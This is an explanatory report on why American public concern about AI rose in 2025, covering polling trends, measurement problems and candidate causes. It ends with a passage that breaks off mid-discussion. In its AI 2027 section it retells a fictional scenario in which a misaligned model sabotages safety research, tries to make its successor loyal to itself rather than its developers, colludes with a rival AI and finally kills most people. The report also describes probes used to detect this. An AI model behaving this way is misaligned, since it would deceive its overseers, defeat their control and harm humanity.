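# What drove the 2025 resurgence of public concern about advanced AI

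## What public concern about AI means, and where it stood in early 2025

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry people express about what the technology may do to their own lives or to humanity. A first wave of alarm came in 2023, after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. The subject was quieter in 2024, then returned to news coverage, politics and ordinary conversation in 2025. Possible causes include a published scenario of AI escaping human control, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, fears about graduate jobs, and the electricity bills of people who live near data centers. Pollsters have studied the question mostly in the United States, so most of what is known about public opinion on AI is about Americans.

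### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work about as well as a capable human. Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to make AGI measurable. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits this into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new information, and tests them with tasks adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent, and both scored zero for long-term storage. Stronger models have come out since. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to using humans as the standard,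 arguing that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general either. Pollsters mostly avoid this dispute by asking about "AI" and letting respondents decide what the term means.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Lawmakers have used the same phrase for much smaller harms. Under a 2025 California bill, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

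Everyday worries are about harms people meet in ordinary life, such as lost jobs, harmed children, higher bills and deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video). Job loss is hard to classify. Fear of a layoff, or for a whole profession, is an everyday worry. Job loss belongs under catastrophic risk only where a writer presents it as humanity becoming obsolete, with machines doing the work, making the decisions and leaving people no say in their own civilization. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) includes both versions in neighboring sentences, asking first whether to "automate away all the jobs" and then whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

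### Concern and salience

Concern, as polls measure it, is how worried people say they are about AI when asked. Salience is how high AI ranks among the issues people raise or vote on unprompted. The two can differ widely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in late May and early June 2026. In that poll, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of all voters polled, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, left AI out of their top two.

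Part of the gap comes from the way pollsters measure concern. They name a danger and ask how worried people are about it, and naming it seems to push the answer up. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were about the end of the human race in general, and 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned. When YouGov asked about particular causes, the figure was 66 percent for nuclear weapons, 53 percent for a pandemic and 46 percent for AI, which came fifth of nine threats. These figures are higher than the general one, even though anyone worried that AI will end humanity should also be worried about the end of humanity in general. A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, so people can answer "somewhat concerned" without being very worried. The AI figure was at least stable. YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the same question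 earlier that month, after a different set of questions, and had also found 46 percent.

Many polls on public concern about AI measure worries unrelated to extinction. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025. Half expected AI to worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and 5 percent expected it to improve that ability. Someone can sincerely expect AI to harm relationships and never consider AI when voting.

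Salience is harder to measure. The usual method, as Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, explains, is to ask people an open question about the most important problem facing the country. Attention is limited, so issues compete, and a pandemic can push immigration off the list without anyone having changed their mind about immigration. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that answers to this question also run together two different things, how much people care about an issue and how badly they think it is going. In slightly simplified form, each issue gets a score from each voter:

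score = b × |S − Q|

Here b is the weight the voter puts on the issue (the weights on all issues add up to 1), S is what the voter wants and Q is what the voter is getting. The issue with the highest score is the voter's most important problem. Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.2 and sees a gap of 3 between S and Q, for a score of 0.6, and gives prices a weight of 0.3 and sees a gap of 4, for a score of 1.2. The voter then names prices as the most important problem. If inflation eases and the gap on prices shrinks to 1, prices score 0.3 and the voter names AI instead, even though neither AI nor the voter's opinion of it has changed.

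Wlezien's data support this. In Gallup polls from 1973 to 2000, Americans named economic problems more often when the economy weakened. A rise in AI's ranking could therefore reflect something about AI, or just that other issues were less pressing that year. The formula also offers one explanation for why some voters expect extinction but seem unconcerned. They may not register a future disaster as a gap between what they want and what they have now. Jain gives a similar explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for voters as long as they do not see the effects in their own lives.

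Politicians may also have reasons to avoid the subject. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs, substantial demand for government intervention and considerable willingness to sign petitions. When they showed people competing political narratives about AI and automation, policy preferences moved in the expected directions, but people became less likely to take part in the petitions. A candidate who campaigns on AI might persuade voters but make them less likely to act, which would help explain why so few candidates had tried.

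### The first wave and the turn to competition

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months prominent researchers were warning about where the technology might lead. The pause letter, published in March 2023 and eventually signed by more than 31,000 people, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists.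 Journalists covered these warnings heavily, but the public seems to have been less interested. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after the two letters. Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who want campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead, so they have an interest in this finding.

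Governments turned towards competition and investment. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Analysts for the California State Assembly had presented the bill as oversight in the face of a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". The change was clearest at the international summits. Britain had held an AI Safety Summit for about 100 people in November 2023. France held an AI Action Summit for more than 1,000 in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025, and announced over €109 billion in investment commitments, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the audience that he had come "to talk about AI opportunity", not AI safety, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. China signed the closing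 declaration, but the United States and Britain did not, for nearly opposite reasons. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, while a British spokesperson complained that it did too little on national security and the practicalities of global governance. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The declaration, published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), does include a short paragraph commending the earlier summits' work on safety, but Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris meeting a "missed opportunity".

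Ordinary people do not appear to have made the same turn. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 38 percent expected more good. Among people in households earning over $200,000, 60 percent expected more good. Fear of losing control of AI had not faded either. Trippenbach and colleagues found that about 60 percent of people worried about it, a share that held steady across several polls. But AI was less salient than other issues. When they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025, AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The public was therefore already uneasy about AI going into the events of 2025 but mostly occupied with other things, which left much more room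 for salience to rise than for concern to.

### What would show that something drove concern

A driver is an event, publication or trend that plausibly raised public concern about AI or made the issue more salient. Calling something a driver implies that the rise would have been smaller without it. That can't be tested directly, but three other tests can serve as substitutes: whether the supposed driver came before the rise (timing), whether it reached many people (reach), and whether those people changed their views more than others did (comparison).

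Timing is often hard to settle because journalists, publishers and politicians follow the public's interests as well as shaping them. Good Authority describes the link between media coverage and salience as a chicken-and-egg question. A burst of articles about AI during a rise in concern may result from that rise.

A film can reach a huge audience and barely change opinion, or change it in a way nobody intended. The best-known example is *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that more than 80 million Americans watched when the American network ABC broadcast it in 1983. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) reports nationwide telephone surveys from that evening, taken before and after the broadcast. The surveys found that the film had not transformed views of armaments or nuclear war. The one surprising change was increased support for President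 Reagan.

However, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the same film and again afterwards, and asked about more than policy. They found a substantial effect on the salience of nuclear war, on estimates of its probability and on intentions to take part in antinuclear activities. So a film can leave policy opinions unchanged and still put its subject on people's minds, which bears directly on AI. Many of the effects also appeared across the whole sample, including people who had not watched, and Schofield and Pavelchak thought that the publicity around the film had contributed. If so, comparing viewers with non-viewers would understate the film's effect, because the argument about it had reached non-viewers too. But the same pattern would appear if some other event that month had worried everyone.

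In a small Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled the audience before and after an hour-long book event in March 2026 and matched the answers of 89 people. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered it. This is roughly the pattern to expect if the arguments themselves changed minds, since only the newcomers would be hearing them for the first time.

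The evidence is still thin. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, given by Soares, who co-wrote it. They answered the second survey right after the talk. Kestin and Soares did not check later whether the change lasted, and they had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend. Only about 180 people were there, so the event itself could hardly have moved national opinion.

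Few of the supposed drivers of 2025 can meet all three tests. National pollsters usually interview a fresh sample each time, so they cannot tell which individuals changed their minds, and they seldom ask whether someone has read a particular book or heard about a particular lawsuit. Worries about jobs or electricity bills are also hard to test because they build up gradually, with no launch date for a before-and-after comparison. For most of the candidates, the evidence consists of dates, audience sizes and the reasons people give pollsters for their concerns about AI.

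## How far concern rose during 2025

Between late 2024 and spring 2026, YouGov repeatedly asked Americans whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. In a poll that ended on December 3, 2024, 35 percent expected positive effects and 34 percent expected negative ones. The negative share rose to 40 percent in early March 2025 (YouGov, 2025), 41 percent in April and 47 percent by the end of June (YouGov, 2025). It then leveled off, at 45 percent in August (YouGov, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), 49 percent in January 2026 (YouGov, *Acceptability of AI Uses*, 2026) and 46 percent around the start of April 2026 (YouGov, *AI*, 2026).

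The other question was how concerned people were about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race. In April 2023, just after the pause letter, 46 percent were concerned. That share fell to 43 percent in November, according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and to 36 percent by December 2024. It then climbed back to about its April 2023 level.

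| YouGov poll | Expect AI's effects on society to be negative | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| November 2023 | – | 43% |
| December 2024 | 34% | 36% |
| March 2025 | 40% | 37% |
| April 2025 | 41% | – |
| June 2025 | 47% | 43% |
| August 2025 | 45% | – |
| January 2026 | 49% | – |
| April 2026 | 46% | 45% |

### How much of the rise could be chance

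Most of these polls had about 1,100 respondents, and YouGov puts the margin of error for a sample of that size at about 4 points. Comparing two polls involves two such errors, which sometimes add up and sometimes cancel out, so the margin on the difference is more than 4 points but less than 8:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The 13-point rise in negative expectations between December 2024 and June 2025 is more than twice what sampling error would plausibly produce, so chance is a very poor explanation. The 6-point rise in extinction concern between March and June 2025 only just exceeds that threshold, but the 9-point rise from December 2024 to April 2026 is more convincing. The earlier fall from 46 to 36 percent is also too large to attribute to sampling error.

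Negative expectations rose 6 points between December and March and another 6 between April and June. Each increase is barely beyond the margin of error, so opinion may have moved in two jumps or climbed steadily.

YouGov also asked about particular effects of AI. Between March and June the share who were very concerned rose from 58 to 63 percent for deepfakes, from 45 to 50 percent for dependence on technology, from 44 to 49 percent for the loss of human creativity and drive, and from 41 to 46 percent for less face-to-face contact. Each 5-point rise would mean little by itself, and the four are not independent evidence, because they come from the same two groups of respondents and an unusually worried group in June would have raised all four. But when YouGov asked again in April 2026, all four figures were within a point of their June level, which makes a fluke in June less likely and suggests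 that the increase lasted.

People under 65 seem to account for nearly all of the rise in negative expectations. In December 2024, YouGov found that 48 percent of Americans aged 65 and over expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 31 percent of younger adults. In August 2025, YouGov found that the oldest group was still at 48 percent, while the younger groups ranged from 37 percent (ages 30 to 44) to 50 percent (ages 45 to 64). Negative expectations also rose among people who used AI at least weekly, from 17 percent in March to 27 percent in June. Some of the June group were probably new to weekly use, since weekly users had grown from 28 to 32 percent of the public.

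Some of the change may have little to do with AI. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI's effect on society so far had been negative rose from 28 percent in December 2024 to 43 percent in February 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought the internet had been good for society fell from 75 to 65 percent, and the share for smartphones fell from 70 to 61 percent. The later survey was about technology in general and included questions about many of its harms, which may have lowered all the ratings. If they didn't, Americans' views of digital technology as a whole worsened, and the change in their views of AI was part of that.

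### Pollsters who found something else

Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned as 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022, 52 percent in 2023, 51 percent in 2024, 50 percent in June 2025 and 52 percent in June 2026. On this measure, concern jumped in 2023, during the first wave of alarm, and has changed little since, including in 2025.

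The national figure stayed flat partly because different groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025 and 55 percent in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 56 to 52 to 47 percent over the same years. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports a similar pattern between the parties. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but their share dropped 9 points between 2023 and June 2025, to 50 percent. The share among Democrats rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in 2025. Republicans may have warmed to AI once a Republican administration was promoting it, though Pew did not test this. YouGov also found the parties about level in August 2025. By April 2026, 51 percent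 of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans told YouGov they expected negative effects on society, a gap barely larger than the sampling error for groups of 300 to 400 people.

Gallup, working with Bentley University, found that the share of Americans who believed AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in May 2025 (*Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, 2025), then rose to 39 percent a year later (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Like YouGov's extinction question, this measure dropped by 9 or 10 points after 2023, then recovered to within a point of its old level without passing it. YouGov's question about society has no 2023 reading in this series, but its 13-point rise probably began near a low point, so some of it may have been a recovery too.

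Rethink Priorities, however, found rising worry rather than a dip. In April 2023 the research organization estimated that 72 percent of American adults worried about AI's negative effects only a little or not at all (Rethink Priorities, 2023). Its *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (2025), which surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025, put the figure at 56 percent. Worry had grown only marginally since the summer of 2024, so most of the increase came before then, when public attention to AI had supposedly faded.

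*Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), by Fathom, a group that promotes new ways of governing AI, compares surveys from September 2024 and from late August and early September 2025. Excitement rose from 32 to 36 percent and concern from 30 to 33 percent, while the share with an equal mix of both fell from 34 to 27 percent. People seem to have been making up their minds, in both directions, but given the margins of error Fathom reports, both rises are close to the smallest change the surveys could detect. A Quinnipiac poll found a much larger rise in concern. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

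### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the polls probably comes from the answer choices they offered. In May 2025, 57 percent of Gallup's respondents said that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In June, 16 percent of YouGov's respondents chose the nearest equivalent, "neither positive nor negative". Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) reports that 31 percent chose "equally positive and negative" when asked about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative effect. Someone who is uneasy but undecided is likely to choose the middle answer in Gallup's poll and a negative one in YouGov's. A popular middle answer can also hide changes in opinion, because a person can go from mildly hopeful to mildly worried and still choose it.

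Pew's main question has a different limitation. Respondents weigh their concern against their excitement, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023, and had become far more concerned by 2025, would give the same answer both times. This could explain why Pew's result was flat while YouGov's rose, although about half the public was not yet more concerned than excited, so Pew's figure still had plenty of room to rise.

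How a question describes AI also affects the answers. Fathom asked how people felt about AI "being developed and incorporated into products and services", and 36 percent said they were somewhat or mostly excited. In the same year, Pew asked about AI in daily life and found 10 percent excited. In early 2023, a Monmouth University poll described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9 percent of respondents expected more good than harm. About two months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question with more answer options, and 48 percent expected more good than harm. These differences are far larger than any change in opinion during 2025, so it makes sense to compare a pollster's figures only with its earlier results for the same question.

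Recruitment is another possible source of error. YouGov's respondents volunteered for its panel, and YouGov weights their answers to match the population on traits such as age, race, education and past vote. Weighting can't correct for unmeasured traits. If people who sign up for online polls read more about AI than others of the same age and education, YouGov's figures will be biased, and the 4-point margin does not cover this error. Pew Research Center instead recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, and Gallup also uses a probability-based panel. Volunteer panels could therefore explain why YouGov's levels differ from other pollsters'. But a constant bias largely cancels out between one YouGov poll and another, so recruitment would explain the 13-point rise only if the panel had changed between December and June in a way that the weighting missed. That seems less likely than an effect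 of wording.

The evidence above covers only the United States, which is not typical. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* covers 25 countries, and in the median country 34 percent of adults were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States, among the highest along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. In 15 of the countries, the most common answer was equal concern and excitement. The report covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether concern rose in other countries during 2025.

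### What the extinction question measures

A more basic objection to YouGov's question about the end of the human race is that it is ambiguous. As Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023, being concerned about "the possibility" of something can mean thinking it probable, thinking it would be terrible, or worrying about it often. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could honestly answer "very concerned" because extinction would kill everyone.

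Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults separately how likely AI was to cause human extinction and how much they worried about AI. Nine percent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 percent thought so within 50 years. Fewer than 10 percent worried a lot about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, 4 percent chose AI and 42 percent chose nuclear war.

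The objection is weaker than these numbers suggest. In April 2023, YouGov also asked about likelihood, and 44 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, almost as many as were concerned about it. If people were concerned mainly because extinction would be so bad, far fewer should have called it likely. Rethink Priorities got lower figures partly because it asked about extinction within 10 and 50 years, while YouGov set no deadline. In the poll that Jain reported in 2026, 27 percent of voters called extinction likely, which is between the YouGov and Rethink Priorities figures.

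Concern is higher still when the danger is vaguer. In December 2025, YouGov found that 75 percent of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, which might mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction. So there is no single number for how many people fear that AI will kill everyone, and "nearly half" is towards the top of the range for Americans. The trend is more reliable than the level because YouGov used almost the same wording each time. People's answers may have reflected both how likely they thought the danger was and how much they dreaded it, but more people reported concern in June 2025 than in December 2024.

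### When the rise happened

The rise in negative expectations that YouGov recorded, from 34 to 47 percent, was over before three of the events that people credit with the resurgence, so those events cannot have caused that rise. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI in late August 2025. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September, and the Statement on Superintelligence, a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, followed in October.

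The three events could have added to public concern. Between YouGov's polls of August 8 to 11, 2025 and January 2026, which span all three, negative expectations rose from 45 to 49 percent. That rise is within the sampling error, and the true change could have been anything from nothing to about 9 points. Concern about extinction, the subject of both the book and the statement, went from 43 percent in June 2025 to 45 percent in April 2026. The events may instead have kept this concern from fading, since it fell 10 points in the 20 months after April 2023 but did not fall in the nine months after June 2025.

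In YouGov's polling, negative expectations about AI had already risen from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent by March 7, 2025. Two other possible causes came later. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control, was published in April, and warnings about graduate jobs were widely reported in May. Either could have contributed to the second rise, between April and June, but if the first rise was real, something else caused it.

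The other pollsters can't date the change this closely. Gallup's increase came between May 2025 and the following summer, and Quinnipiac's between April 2025 and March 2026, so either could have happened mostly in May and June or much later. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), which draws on polling from April to August 2025, fits the earlier date. It reports that Americans increasingly believed AI was having a negative impact on the world, with 49 percent saying so.

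Among young adults, though, concern clearly kept rising after June. Between mid-2025 and mid-2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 8 points in Pew Research Center's surveys. The share who believed that AI does more harm than good rose by 11 points in Gallup's, from 36 to 47 percent, the largest increase of any age group. YouGov's figures for under-30s are too noisy to show a trend. Each comes from fewer than 300 people, and the negative share went from 44 percent in August to 56 percent in January and back to 44 percent in April. So the lawsuit, the book and the statement could have affected young adults, although they came too late to explain the national rise that YouGov measured.

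## The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about AI escaping human control, in April 2025, between the two rises in negative expectations that YouGov recorded that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote their material in a livelier style. The five present the story as their best guess at what might happen, but only one of many possible futures.

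Kokotajlo's history made the scenario more credible. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a forecast of the next five years of AI. He anticipated training runs costing $100 million, American limits on chip exports to China, and models that reason by writing out intermediate steps. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praises this forecast highly, though as Kokotajlo's teammate he is not a neutral judge. Alexander also lists misses, such as a rise in AI-generated propaganda that never came. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the forecast. He left in 2024, saying he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly, and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, although he expected to lose his OpenAI shares as a result. This history doesn't make his next forecast correct, but it made him hard to dismiss as an outsider or as someone selling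 AI.

### The story

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which represents whichever American laboratory is ahead. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that is good at AI research. Each model helps to build the next one, so progress keeps speeding up. The scenario measures this speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

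| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best model | Speed of progress on algorithms, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 times |

AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, which AI does not speed up in the same way. Making algorithmic progress 10 times faster therefore makes overall progress about five times faster. By March 2027, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. By summer, most of OpenBrain's human researchers have little left to contribute.

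China is behind in AI because of the chip restrictions, and in mid-2026 its government combines the country's AI companies into a single effort. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the numbers that encode a trained model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. From then on, OpenBrain's managers and the White House answer every proposal to slow down by pointing out that China is a couple of months behind.

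The danger comes from the way OpenBrain trains its models. The company wants them to be honest, but its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and outside a few easily checked subjects the graders can't tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest. Agent-4 ends up misaligned, with goals that differ from those its developers intended. It works on its successor, Agent-5, and tries to make that model loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

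OpenBrain's safety team finds two clues that Agent-4 may be working against it, though neither is proof. Adding random noise to the model improves its performance on some safety research, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Probes also detect internal activity related to deception and AI takeover when its tasks don't call for it. In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

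In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-5 wins the trust of officials by being extremely useful, and the economy booms. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal that is really an agreement between themselves. In mid-2030 the AI they create together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

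In the "slowdown" ending, the committee locks Agent-4's shared memory and people stay in control. But Alexander expects that if AI turns out to be aligned, power will by default go to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the executive branch, an arrangement he calls "technofeudalism".

### Where the dates came from

The scenario's dates depend mainly on when AI will be able to do all of a leading laboratory's programming, faster and more cheaply than its best engineer. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates this in two ways. The simpler way extends a trend measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people need for programming tasks, then finds the longest tasks that a model usually completes. The time people need for those tasks, called the model's time horizon, was 15 minutes for the best model in March 2025, at 80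 percent reliability. The best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three and a half months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of four and a half months for their forecast.

They also had to decide whether the doublings would keep coming at the same rate. Lifland put 45 percent on faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and Jurkovic put 40 percent on it. If the first doubling takes D months, then

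time for n doublings = D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … = 10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Jurkovic guessed that AI would need a time horizon of about six weeks of work, or 240 hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes. Ten doublings take 45 months with ordinary exponential growth, ending in December 2028, but only about 29 months with the faster growth, ending in August 2027. The assumption about growth alone therefore moves the date by more than a year. The real model also draws each number from a range, adds time for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and subtracts time for the help AI gives to research.

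The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains why growth might speed up. People handle long projects by planning, remembering and splitting the work into smaller jobs, and someone who can do this for a one-year project can probably do it for a two-year one. If AI acquires the same skills, going from one-year projects to two-year projects should be easier than going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks. METR had offered a more mundane explanation for the recent speed-up. Companies had just begun training models to carry out long sequences of actions, and the gains from that might occur only once.

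Peter Johnson, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the starting point hardly matters under the faster-growth assumption. He joked that the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". This is because the total in the formula can never exceed 10D, however large n is, so with D at four and a half months AI reaches a time horizon of any length within 45 months. Suppose the best model in March 2025 had managed only 14-second tasks, 1/64 as long as those it actually managed. This would delay a six-week time horizon by 27 months under exponential growth, but by only about seven months under the faster growth. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way". It replied that nobody should apply the formula to a sloth, since growth would not be faster than exponential at that stage, and that it had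 relied more on its second method.

The second method starts from the date when AI should master a set of realistic AI research tasks, then adds time for each remaining difficulty, such as working with huge codebases or working without feedback. It is less sensitive to Johnson's problem, but most of the added times are informed guesses.

A physicist who writes as titotal found more problems, including a programming error that made AI's contribution to research grow too early. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that the team paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Correcting the problems they had raised, along with some smaller ones, moved the first method's median date, with Lifland's estimates, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of full automation by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The team kept the assumption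 of faster-than-exponential growth and said it should have given it even more weight. Its main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This argument assumes that such an AI will arrive, which is a large part of what the critics doubt.

The team also never thought 2027 as likely as the title suggests. According to AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though he still considered 2027 the single most likely year, and Alexander added that it would have been annoying to change the story. After allowing for factors outside the two models, Lifland's median for automated programming was 2030, and a group of three professional forecasters gave 2033. On his blog, Alexander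 suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures the team imagined would be slower. People who knew only the title or heard about the scenario on a podcast could easily have missed this. In November 2025 the team added a note about it near the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings".

### Who heard about it

Within a few weeks almost a million people had visited the website and 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the scenario with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project. Much of this early audience probably followed AI already, as do Patel's listeners and viewers of AI Explained, a YouTube channel that also covered the scenario. But Kokotajlo also appeared on *Hard Fork*, a *New York Times* technology podcast, and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster whose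 audience has no special interest in AI. On May 15 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published his conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the line "Losing your job may be the best-case scenario".

The following week Douthat interviewed Vice President Vance, who said he had read Kokotajlo's paper. Three months earlier, Vance had told the Paris summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. In July, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours released a YouTube video retelling the scenario, and millions of people watched it.

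These numbers are large for a long document about machine learning but small compared with the change in public opinion. YouGov found a 6-point rise in negative expectations between April and June 2025, which corresponds to about 16 million of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States. Even if every early visitor to the website had been an American adult who turned against AI because of it, the national figure would have risen by less than half a point. The video had a much bigger audience but came out after the rise. The scenario could have caused much of the rise only if its message spread mostly secondhand, through broadcasters, journalists and conversations with friends.

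That is possible, and the timing fits. Concern about extinction, the subject of the race ending, also rose between YouGov's March and June polls. But so did worry about deepfakes and about people spending less time face to face, which play little part in the story. No national pollster seems to have asked Americans whether they had read or heard of *AI 2027*, so nobody can compare those who had with those who hadn't. The scenario's influence is easier to see among politicians and journalists, where a single reader such as Vance matters a great deal.

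### The dispute over speed

Steve Newman, a software engineer, objected that the scenario ignores bottlenecks. His argument, as the AI Futures Project summarizes it, starts from the team's own estimate that reaching superintelligence would take about a hundred years without help from AI. In the story it takes about one, and Newman puts the necessary speed-up at around 250 times. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, limits how much speeding up part of a job can speed up the whole:

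total speed-up = 1 / (share of the work that stays slow + share that speeds up / its own speed-up)

If AI does 95 percent of the work instantly and the other 5 percent takes as long as before, the whole job goes only 20 times faster. A 250-fold speed-up requires the slow part to be less than 0.4 percent of the work. Newman thought some part of AI research would very likely stay slow.

The team endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Greenblatt argued that the usual examples of slow work no longer apply once AI is better than the best people at every research task. The remaining limit would be the computing power needed for experiments. He guessed that the best researchers get about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing power as typical ones, and that AI well beyond the best could get a hundred times as much.

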